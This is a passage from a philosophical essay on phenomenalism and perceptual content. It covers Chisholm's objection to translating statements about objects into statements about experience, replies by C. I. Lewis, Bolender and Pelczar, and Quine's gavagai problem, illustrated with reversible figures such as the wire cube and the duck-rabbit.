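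The premise survives the objection for the cube, and is much safer there than for visual experience in general. The cube still reverses when its image stays fixed on the retina, so the percept can change with no change in the light. There is also little reason to expect a reversal to change the colour of plain black lines.

### Adopting the language of sense-data

In *The Sense-Data Language and External World Skepticism*, Jared Warren goes further in treating the matter as a choice of language. He starts with a sentence nobody disputes, such as "it seems to me that I see a red apple", and adds a rule that lets people infer "I am directly visually aware of a seeming-red-apple". He calls the seeming-red-apple a sense-datum.

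Warren uses an imaginary world containing just two indivisible particles to answer the worry that his rule creates objects out of words. In ordinary English, there are two things in this world, but someone who also counts the pair as a thing will say there are three. Warren thinks they don't disagree about any fact, because they use "there are" in slightly different senses. Similarly, people who adopt his rule speak truly in their own language when they say that sense-data exist.

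Warren favours saying that the cube is one stimulus that produces two different sense-data. He can say this because he places sense-data at the end of the brain's processing, after the visual system has settled on a cube. Yet his rule also implies that the two percepts share something. Anna seems to see twelve lines whichever corner is in front, so she is aware of a seeming-pattern-of-lines each time. The rule doesn't determine whether this is one lasting sense-datum or two that match. Warren regards most such questions as decisions about how to talk, a view close to David Lewis's.

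He also thinks that complex sense-data consist of simpler ones. If the simple ones in Anna's case were only patches of colour, the two percepts of the cube would have exactly the same parts. To keep the percepts distinct, Warren must either include simple qualities of depth among the parts or allow the same parts to combine in different ways.

Lee (2024) argues in *A Theory of Sense-Data* that every experience presents the person with some particular thing. He argues that this thing can't be an external object, because a hallucination can be just like a perception and both are the same kind of experience. He identifies sense-data with brain states as experienced by the person who has them. Their qualities differ in kind from those of objects, so a sense-datum could have a quality that corresponds to depth without having a near side and a far side.

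Lee holds that what an experience is like consists in the sense-data the person is aware of, so a reversal must change some of them. Whether others stay the same depends on which brain states are conscious. Most neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex don't change their activity when the percept changes, but this doesn't show that their steady activity is part of what the animal experiences.

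A phenomenalist can translate statements about objects into statements about either sense-data or percepts, but the two translations differ in size. Price called all the actual and possible sense-data that belong to one object a "family". Firth points out that percepts also vary with the viewer's attitude, so an object made of percepts would be a "nation" of many families. The wire cube, for example, has one mosaic but at least two percepts from a single position. Firth suggests that a translation need not mention the whole nation. When a hungry man and a heckler each say "this is a tomato", they may mean different things, and each meaning may involve only a few of the families.

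## The doorknob and the red-lit wall: translating objects into appearances

A phenomenalist who wants to translate statements about objects has to say which experiences follow from an object's being there. In *Factual Phenomenalism*, Bolender (1998) sets out the best-known example, which comes from C. I. Lewis. Suppose there is a doorknob in front of Anna. According to Lewis, it follows that if she seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to begin reaching for it, she would in all probability seem to feel one.

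The word "seemed" keeps this conditional about experience. "If Anna reached out" would mention her arm, a physical object. A finished translation would also have to avoid "doorknob" and "reaching", as Bolender points out, but they are harmless in an illustration.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* divides such a conditional into a sensory cue, a felt action and an expected experience. Anna's judgment that she is seeing a table differs from a judgment that she is seeing a horse, or hallucinating a table, in what she expects to experience if she acts. "There is a doorknob in front of Anna" therefore entails an unlimited number of conditionals, one for each way she might test it.

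A few tests are usually enough for practical purposes. Suppose Anna thinks there is an even chance that the round patch in the dark hall is a doorknob. If it is, she has a 99% chance of seeming to feel one when she reaches out. If it isn't, the chance is 2%. By Bayes' rule, the feeling raises her confidence from 50% to about 98%. A second, independent test of the same quality raises it to about 99.96%. The second test adds less than the first, as C. I. Lewis said, and no number of tests makes her certain.

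Readers disagree about whether Lewis was a translational phenomenalist. On one reading, he denied that conditionals about experience exhaust the meaning of a statement about an object. The Stanford article reads him as holding that the statement and its full set of conditionals entail each other. On both readings, the statement entails the conditionals, an entailment Chisholm denied in 1948.

### Chisholm's argument

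"This tile is square" entails "this tile has four sides", whatever else we learn about the tile. "Tom is a bird" is more loosely connected with "Tom can fly". Someone who learns that Tom is a bird will expect him to fly, but will drop that expectation on learning that he is a penguin. Chisholm argued that "there is a doorknob" is connected with experiences of doorknobs only in this looser way.

Let P be a statement about an object and R a conditional about experience.

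1. If P entails R, it is impossible for P to be true and R false.
2. So if P entails R, then P together with any further statement Q also entails R.
3. Some statement Q is compatible with P, and P and Q together make R false.
4. So P does not entail R.

In Bolender's version, Q is the statement that Anna can't move her limbs but hallucinates moving them. There can then be a doorknob in front of her that she seems to see and seems to reach for, yet she is unlikely to seem to feel it. The Stanford article uses a simpler Q, that her fingertips are permanently numb.

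C. I. Lewis could hardly reject the first step, because he had helped make that account of entailment standard. In 1918 he published a system of logic in which one statement strictly implies another if it is impossible for the first to be true and the second false.

In Chisholm's colour example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, P is "this is red" and R is "redness will appear". If we add that someone is looking at the thing under normal conditions, and that red things look red under those conditions, R follows. If we add instead that the lights are blue, and that red things don't look red under blue light, it follows that R is false. Both additions are compatible with P, so P doesn't settle by itself whether redness will appear.

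A translation has to state conditions both necessary and sufficient for the truth of the original. If Chisholm's argument generalises, no statement purely about experience is necessary for the truth of any statement about an object. Pelczar notes that Fumerton dates the demise of phenomenalism to Chisholm's paper.

### Why adding conditions does not help

Mentioning the lighting does not repair the translation, as the example of a coloured wall shows. In the table, each wall reflects a fixed share of the red, green and blue light that falls on it. The numbers are invented.

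| Wall | Share of red, green and blue that it reflects | Red, green and blue in the lighting | Red, green and blue reaching the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 100, 100, 100 (white light) | 90, 90, 90 |
| White | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 100, 10, 10 (red light) | 90, 9, 9 |
| Red | 0.9, 0.09, 0.09 | 100, 100, 100 (white light) | 90, 9, 9 |
| Red | 0.9, 0.09, 0.09 | 0, 0, 100 (blue light) | 0, 0, 9 |

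A red wall under blue light sends no red light to the eye, so a wall can be red without looking red. A white wall under red light sends the eye the same light as a red wall under white light. If the wall fills Anna's view, she can't tell by looking which of the two she is seeing, so a wall can also look red when it is white.

The phenomenalist might therefore translate only the longer statement "the wall is red and the light is white", but then the translation has to cover the light as well. Perhaps "the light is white" means that a white card would look white. But the card is another object, and it would look red to Anna if she were wearing red glasses. So the phenomenalist adds that she isn't wearing red glasses, and translates this as "if she seemed to touch the bridge of her nose, she would seem to feel only skin". But that is also true of someone wearing red glasses who has numb fingertips.

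The trouble is that each new condition is another statement about objects, which needs a translation of its own and is open to the same objection. The translation's length is not the problem, since phenomenalists always expected it to be very long.

The New World Encyclopedia credits Firth with a stronger argument about white wallpaper under red light, though a reader's comment there traces it to the appendix of Chisholm's 1957 book *Perceiving*. The argument is that no amount of experience could show whether the wallpaper is white and the light red, or the wallpaper red and the light white. That seems too strong. If Anna took her own lamp into the room, white wallpaper would normally come to look different from red. But "Anna takes a lamp into the room" describes objects, so the phenomenalist can't use this answer without translating that sentence into appearances too.

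### C. I. Lewis's reply

C. I. Lewis replied the same year in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). He said that Chisholm had misunderstood the words "in all probability". He claimed that when P entails a statement of probability, P and Q together need not entail it.

Suppose that 1,000 people each seem to see a doorknob that is really there and seem to reach for it. Ten have numb fingertips and feel nothing, and the other 990 feel a doorknob. Given that the doorknob is there and that a person seems to see it and seems to reach for it, the probability that they feel a doorknob is 99%. Given numb fingertips as well, the probability is zero, which does not contradict the first figure.

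This is right about probability, but it doesn't obviously save the entailment. The Stanford article points out that on C. I. Lewis's own theory, a statement such as "given that there is a doorknob and that you see it and reach for it, you will probably feel it" is true a priori if it is true at all, so we can know it without looking at the world. It would hold whether or not Anna's hall contained a doorknob. So it can't be part of what someone tells us about the hall by saying that it contains a doorknob.

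He needed a statement about Anna's actual situation, namely that if she seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach for it, she would probably seem to feel it. This statement tells us something about her hall because it could be false. But this again raises Chisholm's question of whether it could be false while the doorknob is there.

C. I. Lewis thought that probability is always relative to evidence, and that evidence ultimately consists of present and remembered experience. On this view, the answer depends on the history of Anna's numbness.

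- If her fingertips went numb a moment ago and she hasn't noticed, her memories still support the expectation that she will feel the doorknob. The conditional remains true, although the expectation will be disappointed.
- If her fingertips tingle, she has an additional cue. A conditional that mentions the tingling would predict that she won't feel the doorknob, but the original conditional doesn't mention it and can still be true.
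- If they have been numb for years, without any tingling, her memories are of reaching for doorknobs and feeling nothing. They don't support the expectation, so the conditional is false even though there is a doorknob.

The third case is the hardest for him. Firth dealt with the problem in 1950, calling it perceptual relativity because how things appear depends on the conditions of perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Firth's discussion for a possible answer. Most of us expect to feel something hard when we reach for a doorknob, and this expectation is part of the thought we express with the word "doorknob". A person whose memories never supported the expectation would not have had our thought. So even if the conditional fails for that person, this doesn't show that our thought lacks the entailment.

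A problem with this answer is that Anna and her neighbour may agree that there is a doorknob on the door and yet mean different things, because one of them has numb hands. C. I. Lewis also wanted his conditionals to cover what anyone would experience, since objects are public. But he allowed only one person's experience as evidence for them, and it is hard to see how Anna could know from her own experience alone what people with different bodies would experience.

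### Quine and Sellars

Quine and Wilfrid Sellars, like Chisholm and Firth, had studied under C. I. Lewis at Harvard. Quine agreed that "there is a doorknob" entails nothing about experience on its own, but he still thought experience tests our beliefs. He concluded that it tests them in groups, because single statements about objects have "no fund of experiential implications to call their own".

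Suppose Anna believes that the wall and the light are white and that her eyes are normal, so she predicts that the wall will look white, but it looks red. At least one of her beliefs is false, but the experience doesn't settle which. If Quine is right, the phenomenalist can't match statements about objects with statements about experience one at a time, because statements about objects have consequences for experience only as a group. Chisholm, by contrast, held that Anna's spontaneous belief that she is seeing a doorknob is justified without any inference from how things appear, unless something counts against it.

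Sellars published his criticisms in 1963. Pelczar's summary on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists three of them among the most influential objections to the view. One is that phenomenalists cheat by mentioning observers and their surroundings in the "if" part of their conditionals, and another is that they rely on physical space and time. Both objections apply to Anna's walk of thirty degrees round the wire cube, which distinguished the cube from its reversed twin.

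Sellars argued that a generalisation about experiences alone, with no mention of the body or the place, holds only because of where and how a person lives. For example, "whenever I seem to see a round gleam at that height and seem to reach, I seem to feel something hard" may be true of Anna because her house has doors with metal knobs, but it would fail if she moved to a tent. It therefore can't serve as a law about what anyone would experience.

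Phenomenalists have tried to answer the point about space and time. In a review of Pelczar's 2015 book *Sensorama*, Simon describes Pelczar's "radical phenomenalism", on which spacetime and everything in it are logical constructions. Selves and intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about things, are too.

Sellars's remaining criticism is that people need physical vocabulary to describe the experiences themselves. He held, for instance, that nobody can understand "looks red" without understanding "is red". This is directly relevant to reversible figures.

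### What reversible figures add

Chisholm changes how something looks by changing the viewing conditions. When an ambiguous figure reverses, its look changes while the light and the viewpoint stay the same. A hollow mask looks almost the same as an ordinary mask, although it is a different object.

| What happens | Object | Light and viewpoint | How things look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue lamp replaces a white one over a red book | Same | Different | Different |
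| A wire cube reverses | Same | Same | Different |
| A hollow mask replaces an ordinary one | Different | Much the same | Much the same |
| A white wall in red light replaces a red wall in white light | Different | Different | Same |

A translation must let us infer the appearances from the object and the object from the appearances. The red book and the reversing cube are problems for the first inference because one object goes with different appearances, while the mask and the wall are problems for the second because different objects go with the same appearance. Premise 2, that appearance alone doesn't settle which object is present, concerns the second inference. So a reversal by itself supports Chisholm's conclusion more directly than it supports premise 2.

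It also makes his conclusion harder to avoid. Let P be "a wire cube with corner C nearest hangs in front of Anna", and let R be "if she seemed to look at it with one eye, C would in all probability look nearer than F". Going by Stetza and Kayser's average durations, people see the more stable percept of the drawn cube about 60% of the time. If a wire cube behaves similarly, C may look farther away than F at least 40% of the time. R is then false, although P is true and the lighting is excellent.

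With the red book, the phenomenalist could name the missing condition, white light. Here the light, the distance and the direction of view are already fixed. Adding "provided she sees the cube with C in front" would make R true but empty, because R would then mean only that C will look nearer if C looks nearer. Specifying where she looks would only make one appearance more likely, since the corner nearest her point of gaze tends to appear in front. Specifying the state of her brain might do better, but her brain is another physical object, which the phenomenalist would also have to translate into appearances.

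The phenomenalist could weaken the prediction to "C and F will look nearer by turns". But that is true of the wire cube, the reversed cube and a flat drawing of either, so we can't use it to determine which of them is there.

Chisholm's argument would be just as good without reversible figures. Reversals supply one more statement Q for it, one that is unusually hard to include in a description of normal conditions because the obvious way of describing it mentions the appearance that R was supposed to predict.

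### Lines and colours, or duck-looks

Suppose Ben sees an animal's head in the mist, with two long shapes pointing left. The phenomenalist can describe the appearance as a grey patch of a certain outline with a dark dot in it. This description is definite and uses no words for animals, but it fits a duck facing left and a rabbit facing right equally well, so it doesn't determine which animal is there.

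Alternatively, the phenomenalist can say that it looks to Ben like a duck. This distinguishes his present experience from the one he would have after a reversal, though it doesn't rule out a decoy or a rabbit that he has mistaken for a duck. But, as with the drawing on the mug, the word "duck" makes the translation circular. So the phenomenalist has to choose between a neutral description that fits too many objects and a circular one that fits fewer.

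One reply accepts the neutral description and adds the further experiences that a full translation includes anyway. The series for a duck contains quacking and wet feathers, which the series for a rabbit lacks. But the translation then relies on conditions like "walk closer" and "touch it", the sort that Chisholm and Sellars objected to, so the reply works only if the phenomenalist can answer their objections.

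The other reply tries to define "duck-looking" without mentioning ducks. On C. I. Lewis's account of concepts, an experience of a table differs from an experience of a horse in what the person expects to follow. Similarly, perhaps a duck-look is one that comes with expecting the long shapes to feel hard, and a rabbit-look is one that comes with expecting them to feel soft and bend.

That would suit Ben at the lake better than Ben with his mug. When he looks at the mug, he expects the whole figure to feel like glazed china whether he sees it as a duck or a rabbit, yet the two look different to him. One could say that the duck-look is the one that would make him expect hardness if he thought he was looking at an animal. But an animal is a physical object, so the phenomenalist would have to define "animal" in the same way.

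The phenomenalist's third option is to give the two kinds of experience names, say "D" and "E", and to list which other experiences D tends to come with. Sellars would object that people could learn what "D" stands for only by learning that it is how ducks look. The phenomenalist can answer that how people learn a word needn't be part of what it means. Many people learn "crimson" from a box of crayons, for example, but crayons aren't part of the word's meaning.

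The answer shows that there may be a kind of experience that we can identify only by using the word "duck", although the experience itself doesn't depend on ducks. But this isn't enough for the translational phenomenalist, whose claim is about language. If people can understand the sentence about D only once they know what a duck is, the sentence doesn't explain what "duck" means. This is less of a problem for a phenomenalist whose claim is about the world rather than about sentences.

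### Sameness of experience without translation

Bolender makes a claim of that kind, that there can be no physical difference without a difference in experience. He accepts that Chisholm refuted translational phenomenalism, but observes that materialism survived a very similar objection. Materialists once hoped to say that someone is in pain if and only if certain nerve fibres are firing. Hilary Putnam then suggested that creatures with different insides, or even computers, could be in pain, so that no single physical condition is necessary for it. Many materialists fell back on supervenience, the claim that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, and Bolender reverses that claim.

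He imagines two Books for each possible world. The sensory Book contains every truth about experience in that world, including which experiences would make which others probable. The physical Book contains every truth about physical things. According to the first version of his "factual phenomenalism", worlds with the same sensory Book have the same physical Book. This doesn't require any sentence in one Book to translate a sentence in the other.

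Bolender borrows an analogy from David Armstrong. A nation consists only of people and the relations between them. But someone can understand "the United States entered World War II" without knowing which members of Congress decided what, and no list of facts about individuals gives the sentence's meaning. Likewise, the facts about experience might determine that there is a doorknob, even though no list of them means the same as "there is a doorknob".

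The first version of the claim is too weak. Suppose a world matched ours in all its sensory truths except that one colour impression was slightly darker. Because its sensory Book would differ from ours, the claim would allow it to differ physically by any amount, and it could contain nothing but a single object resembling a toothbrush bristle. Bolender therefore restates the claim in terms of degrees: worlds with very similar sensory Books must have very similar physical Books. He doesn't hold the converse, since two worlds could be physically identical even if people in one of them saw the colours reversed.

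Because the claim is about whole Books, a small part of the sensory Book does not guarantee any physical fact. Ayer thought otherwise, saying that if his telephone turned into a flowerpot before his eyes, he would not conclude that it had never been a telephone. Bolender agrees about that case but describes another, in which a voice from nowhere predicts many bizarre events, such as chicks with tiny umbrellas coming out of a crack in the earth, and each one happens. The voice then announces that there have never been any physical objects. Bolender thinks that someone who had experienced all this should at least hesitate to say that there had ever been a telephone.

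This kind of phenomenalism doesn't make Anna certain of her doorknob, but Bolender claims that it leaves her better off than representative realism does. On his view, she infers unobserved parts of the sensory Book from observed ones, as when she infers that the sun will rise tomorrow. Many such inferences prove correct, which supports the practice. A representative realist infers things that nobody can experience directly, so inferences of that type can't be supported in the same way. Mark Sainsbury objects that the two inferences clash with experience on exactly the same occasions, and are therefore equally secure. Bolender answers that the risk lies in believing in a whole realm of things that may not exist, rather than in making a wrong prediction.

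Reversible figures don't threaten the claim about Books. Two percepts of one drawing would count against it only if every difference in experience required a difference in the drawing, and Bolender doesn't say that. Two objects that give the same percept, such as the two masks, would refute it only if they gave the same experiences in every possible test, but someone who looked at the masks from behind would see the difference.

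### Objects as chances of experience

Pelczar's successor theory is an account of what objects are. According to the abstract of his book *Phenomenalism*, a rock is a tendency towards the experiences people have when they perceive one. A potential for one such experience isn't enough, because there is a potential for dreaming of a gold brick where there is no brick. The experiences must also cohere with the totality of potential experiences, as waking experiences do and dreams don't.

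Pelczar thinks that Chisholm's argument doesn't apply to his theory, because Chisholm was arguing against the idea that a potential for experience consists in the truth of a conditional, "if you had these experiences, you would have those". Pelczar models his potentials on radioactivity. An atom of radon has about a 50% chance of decaying within four days. It needs no trigger, and as far as anyone knows, nothing further about the atom explains this chance. The doorknob is likewise a potential that may go unrealised. If Anna's fingertips are numb, she doesn't realise the potential by touch, but it still exists.

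This avoids the refutation, because there is no longer a conditional for Q to make false. But Pelczar still has to specify which potentials count, and he defines the mental features of the world as those we can describe completely using words for the qualities of experience and neutral words such as "cause" and "potential". His own examples include "experience as of envatted brains", and an experience as of a duck would presumably count too. A critic who agrees with Sellars will say that these phrases get their meaning from words for physical things. Since Pelczar offers an identity and not a translation, he can reply that the phrase only has to pick out the right experience. The circularity is therefore less damaging to him than to Ayer, but his definition still relies on such phrases.

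In much of his 2019 paper, Pelczar responds to attempts to imagine a world with our experiences but different objects. In one such world, a computer feeds all our experiences to brains in vats on a barren planet, so there are no trees. Pelczar grants that this world might contain every experience that ours does, but argues that it also has a potential that ours lacks, because someone there could see the vats. Even if a law of nature prevented anyone from seeing them, people there would see them but for that law, which isn't true of our world. He gives a similar reply about a world whose water has no molecules. To imagine it, we have to imagine a trick, a law or a fantastic run of luck that keeps scientists from finding out, and each brings potentials that our world doesn't have.

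Another attempt describes a world of only disembodied minds, which cause one another to have exactly the experiences that we have or could have. Pelczar agrees that the potentials match ours, but says that this world contains trees too. On his view, the minds don't replace the trees but explain why there are trees, much as a new theory in physics might. Readers who find it obvious that such a world has no trees won't accept this, and their disagreement with him is close to a disagreement about phenomenalism itself. J. L. Mackie objects, according to the PhilPapers summary, that if nothing lies behind the conditionals about experience, their truth gives us at most a convincing appearance of a physical world.

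Armstrong objected that there can't be free-floating powers, because something non-modal must have them. A wine glass, for example, can shatter because of how its atoms are arranged. Pelczar answers with radon again. We can imagine a world in which each radon atom has a 90% chance of decaying within four days, but by an extraordinary coincidence only about half of them do. Everything that actually happens there is the same as here, but the potentials differ, so they don't depend on what actually happens. This is a good reply to the claim that every potential needs a further basis, but a weaker reply to the worry about free-floating powers, because the potential to decay belongs to an atom, whereas a potential for experience doesn't belong to anything more basic.

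According to Riley, Pelczar's 2023 book adds an ideal spacetime with enough ideal observers to occupy every perspective from which anyone could perceive a thing. This is meant to explain how different people can be conscious of the same objects although each has only their own sensations. Riley objects that the construction takes this agreement for granted. He thinks the real question is why different people in the same position have similar sensations, and that the best explanation is that they have similar nervous systems, which phenomenalists can describe in their own terms. He also suspects a hidden realism in Pelczar's claim that the physical world causes the regularities in our experience, since a phenomenalist should think the physical world is nothing more than possibilities of experience.

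Riley prefers Mill's simpler version and doubts that conditionals about sensation raise any special problem. He says that if someone correctly identifies an apple and perceives it, the familiar group of sensations is certain to follow in practice, with allowances for drugs or a fever. The wire cube is an awkward case for this claim, because Anna can identify it correctly, in good health and good light, and see first C and then F in front. So the group of sensations that belongs to the cube must include both percepts, and it isn't certain which one she has at a given moment. Mill can allow this, provided that "the sensations of a cube" means the whole group.

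Pelczar's theory easily allows for ambiguity, because a thing can be a potential for two kinds of experience. To use ambiguity against him, a critic would need two different objects that match in every potential for experience, and the objects in the cases so far don't. The reversed cube would look different from the side, and a duck would sound different from a rabbit. Even if two descriptions of an object agreed on every possible experience, Pelczar would say that they describe one object. He compares scientific theories that agree on every possible observation to two projections of the Earth's surface, which draw Australia differently but convey the same geography. That is plausible for theories in physics, such as the two versions of quantum mechanics that John von Neumann proved equivalent. It is less plausible for Quine's example of "a rabbit" and "a collection of attached rabbit parts",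 because anyone who sees the one sees the other, yet a rabbit is not the same thing as one of its feet.

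## Rabbit, rabbit part or rabbit surface: what fixes the object of an experience

A long enough series of experiences will distinguish a duck from a rabbit, but not a rabbit from its attached parts. Suppose Anna watches a rabbit cross a lawn in good light. She also sees the side of it that faces her, one of its attached ears, and the part of its life that passes while she looks. Her experience is plainly of a rabbit, but it is hard to say what makes it an experience of the rabbit rather than of one of these other things.

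### Gavagai

Quine raised this problem for words in 1960, with a story that Gregory retells in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*. A linguist in a foreign country sees a rabbit run across the trail and hears a local speaker shout "Gavagai!" She guesses that it means "rabbit". To check, she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as a foot still on the rabbit, and a rabbit stage, a short stretch of a rabbit's life. So the speaker would agree in the same situations whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage".

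The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Quine answers that she must first decide which local phrase means "is the same as", and she can adjust that decision to fit any of the three translations.

| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of the phrase she takes for "is the same as" | Answer for the ear and the foot |
|---|---|---|
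| Rabbit | Is the same as | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | Belongs to the same rabbit as | Yes |
| Rabbit stage | Is a stage of the same rabbit as | Yes |

She can adjust her translations of plurals and number words in the same way. As Williams (2008) summarises the result in *Gavagai again*, these schemes hardly differ in which sentences come out true. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of the three the speaker refers to, and he thought the same was true of English speakers and the word "rabbit".

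The duck-rabbit differs from Anna's case in that its viewers have two percepts, while she has one, and nobody reports that a rabbit suddenly turned into a collection of rabbit parts. An animal in the mist can't be both a duck and a rabbit, but a rabbit, its ear and its present stage can all be on the lawn together. A closer look would show Anna whether the animal was a duck, but no look could show her that it was a rabbit rather than undetached rabbit parts. If she walks round the rabbit, she will learn that it has another side, but not whether her first experience was of the rabbit or only of the side that faced her.

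### Searle and the first person

In 1987 the philosopher John Searle replied to Quine in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*. Quine had limited the evidence about meaning to the stimuli that reach speakers and the sounds they are disposed to make in response. Searle thought this left out the most obvious evidence, that each of us knows what we mean. When he says "rabbit", he knows he doesn't mean "rabbit stage".

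Searle also argued that if Quine were right, nobody could understand him. To follow the story about the linguist, we have to grasp the difference between a rabbit and a rabbit stage, and on Quine's view there is no such difference in what we mean. Quine's usual response was that we can take the words of our own language at face value. Searle thought Quine had no right to this response, since "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy".

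Gregory defends Quine. He says we understand the story because "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" play different roles within English. An English speaker will agree, for example, that a rabbit can live for years but not that a rabbit stage can. This is compatible with Quine's view that nothing fixes what the whole system of words refers to. Gregory thinks that when Searle looks inward, he finds his own habit of translating English into English word for word, which is far easier than any alternative. A hunter whose friend asks him to spear a rabbit for a feast, for instance, doesn't ask whether he should spear a rabbit or a rabbit stage.

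Gregory's explanation accounts for the feeling that the difference is plain, but it would explain the feeling equally well if the feeling were correct, so the exchange doesn't settle who is right about meaning. That question matters less for experience. Anna can look at the rabbit and think "there goes a rabbit", then "there goes a series of rabbit stages". Her thoughts differ, but the animal looks the same to her both times. So even if Searle is right that her first thought is definitely about a rabbit, the way the rabbit looks doesn't explain why.

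### Can phenomenal character fix the object?

Terence Horgan, George Graham and John Tienson give an explanation that doesn't depend on how the rabbit looks. In 2007 they wrote that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" is a different experience from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". Horgan and Graham developed the idea in a 2012 paper. On their view, thought itself has a phenomenal character, over and above any images, sounds or feelings. For example, "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be heard as a remark about relatives who visit or about going to see them. The sound is the same, but according to Horgan and Tienson the total experience is different.

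Horgan and his colleagues argue that we have thoughts with determinate content, that the physical facts can't determine it, as Quine held, and that only phenomenal character is left to do so. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013), objects to each step. Some of our thoughts may be less determinate than we suppose, and introspection is a poor guide to such a theoretical question. Philosophers have proposed many accounts of how physical facts could determine content, and Horgan and his colleagues don't show that all of them fail. Even if the physical facts weren't enough, ordinary sensory experience might supply the rest.

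Pautz's most direct objection concerns Elmer, a hunter who sees a rabbit and says "there's a rabbit". If the thought of a rabbit and the thought of an undetached rabbit part each have their own character, it should be possible to swap the two characters while everything else about Elmer stays the same. On the view of Horgan and his colleagues, Elmer would then be thinking about a rabbit part. Pautz finds this absurd, because Elmer would still be attending to the whole animal, using all his words as before and insisting that he meant the rabbit.

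In a similar case, Charlie has a thought with the phenomenal character that supposedly makes it about a picture on the wall behind him. But the words "there is a clock on the wall" run through his head, he is disposed to imagine a clock, and he would turn round if someone asked him the time. It is hard to believe he is thinking of a picture.

Horgan and his colleagues could say that such cases are impossible, because the character of a thought can't occur without the images and dispositions that normally go with it. Pautz replies that they need to explain why it can't. They hold that this character is distinct from everything sensory, and distinct kinds of experience can usually occur separately, as when a deaf person sees without hearing. This puts pressure on their view but doesn't refute it, since some distinct things might be necessarily connected. The later article *Cognitive Phenomenology*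 defends the view against these "mix-and-match cases", and Pitt's book *The Quality of Thought* (2024) argues that the content of a thought is a kind of phenomenal character. Pitt considers our first-person knowledge of our thoughts more secure than any commitment to explaining the mind scientifically. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object more modestly that the arguments don't establish that content and character vary together as the view requires.

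Pautz agrees that experience is the source of determinate content, but he thinks that sensory experience is enough. He adapts David Lewis's theory that people have the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation gives them. Suppose that Karl sees something round and reaches for it. We could interpret him as wanting a round thing and believing that there is one in front of him, or as wanting a saucer of mud and believing that there is one in front of him. Both interpretations would explain his reaching, but only the first makes his belief reasonable given what he has seen. Elmer likewise attends to a whole animal, so the best interpretation will give him beliefs about rabbits. A follower of Quine will ask what makes an interpretation best, and Pautz admits that he can't yet say.

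Even a successful theory of this kind would not explain which rabbit Anna's experience is of. Like the passer-by who saw the twin sisters, she could have matching experiences of two different rabbits. Horgan and his colleagues accept this, and claim only that phenomenal character fixes the contents that two people would share if they were alike on the inside, whatever their surroundings. Such contents don't include particular things, or even natural kinds such as rabbits. So phenomenal character might fix that Anna's experience is of a whole animal with a rabbit's looks, but something else has to determine which animal it is.

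### General content and a particular thing

Many philosophers think experience has only general content. On their view, Anna's experience presents the world as containing a rabbit-shaped thing a few metres ahead, and no particular thing is part of that content. On the rival view, the content is singular and includes the very rabbit she sees. *Frege's Puzzle for Perception* (Millar 2016) sets out both views, and Michael Tye has defended each at different times.

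The singular view easily explains why the experiences of two identical rabbits are about different things. It has trouble with hallucinations, where there is no object for the content to include, though its defenders can say that the content then has a gap. Millar thinks a less familiar problem is worse. A very long dog called Stretch is standing round a pillar that hides his middle. At first you seem to see two dogs, one on each side. Later, from the same spot, you see a single dog. On the singular view, both experiences seem to have the same content, that Stretch has his back half on the left of the pillar and his front half on the right. Yet the first experience was mistaken and the second was correct, and they differ in what they are like and in how they would make you react.

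Stretch is close to a reversible figure, since the same pattern of light can look like one animal or two. The case gives good reason to think that content can't consist only of the objects seen and their locations. But a defender of singular content could add general content, so that the first experience also presents *two* dogs, and Millar himself notes that some versions combine singular and general content. The case therefore counts most heavily against the simplest singular view.

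If content is general, causal contact is the natural candidate for determining which particular thing an experience is of. Anna's experience is of this rabbit because light from this rabbit caused it. That deals with twins and identical rabbits but not with Quine's alternatives, because the light also comes from the rabbit's facing side and its present stage. *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* explains that evolution doesn't help here, just as it didn't with squares and regular diamonds, because a mechanism that detects rabbits detects undetached rabbit parts equally well.

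That paper proposes that attention and visual grouping select the object. The rabbit's parts lie close together, share a colour and a continuous outline, and move together, so the visual system groups them into one thing. Anna can then attend to that thing, much as attending differently to the duck-rabbit brings out one animal or the other. There is some evidence that grouping marks out the candidates for attention. People who glimpse several shapes sometimes combine features of different ones, such as the colour of one and the form of another, and do so more often within a visual group than between groups.

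Grouping explains well why Anna doesn't take herself to be seeing a loose ear or a momentary slice of a rabbit. It is less clear that grouping rules out a whole collection of attached parts, or a long series of connected stages, because those have the same outline as the rabbit and move in the same way. To rule these out, Anna would have to experience the grouped thing as one lasting individual, and grouping alone doesn't establish that it looks like one individual rather than a well-organised collection.

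In a tracking experiment published by Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm in 1988, people saw a set of shapes on a screen, a few of which flashed before they all moved about at random. People could usually still pick out about four of the shapes that had flashed, although these looked just like the rest. People can also keep track of shapes that change colour or form as they move. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs suggested in 1992 that vision opens something like a file for each object and updates it as new information arrives. They compared this to the crowd who shout that it's a bird, it's a plane, it's Superman, and who change their minds about what the thing is while looking at one thing throughout.

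On this account, when Ben's drawing reverses, the file stays open and its contents change from "duck" to "rabbit". His experience is of the same ink on the same mug before and after, which may be why he is sure that nothing on the mug has changed. If an animal in the mist looks like one kind and then another, he can likewise keep thinking "that animal" while changing his mind about its kind. The reference of the experience would then stay fixed while its content changed. The evidence for this is indirect, however. Ben's mug doesn't move, so he could keep track of the drawing just by looking at the same place.

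If an experience is of whatever vision keeps track of, tracking also rules out a momentary rabbit stage as the object of Anna's experience, because such a stage doesn't last long enough to be followed across a lawn. But tracking doesn't settle whether her experience is of a rabbit or of a long series of rabbit stages, since anyone who follows one also follows the other.

### Smithson's rules for "that"

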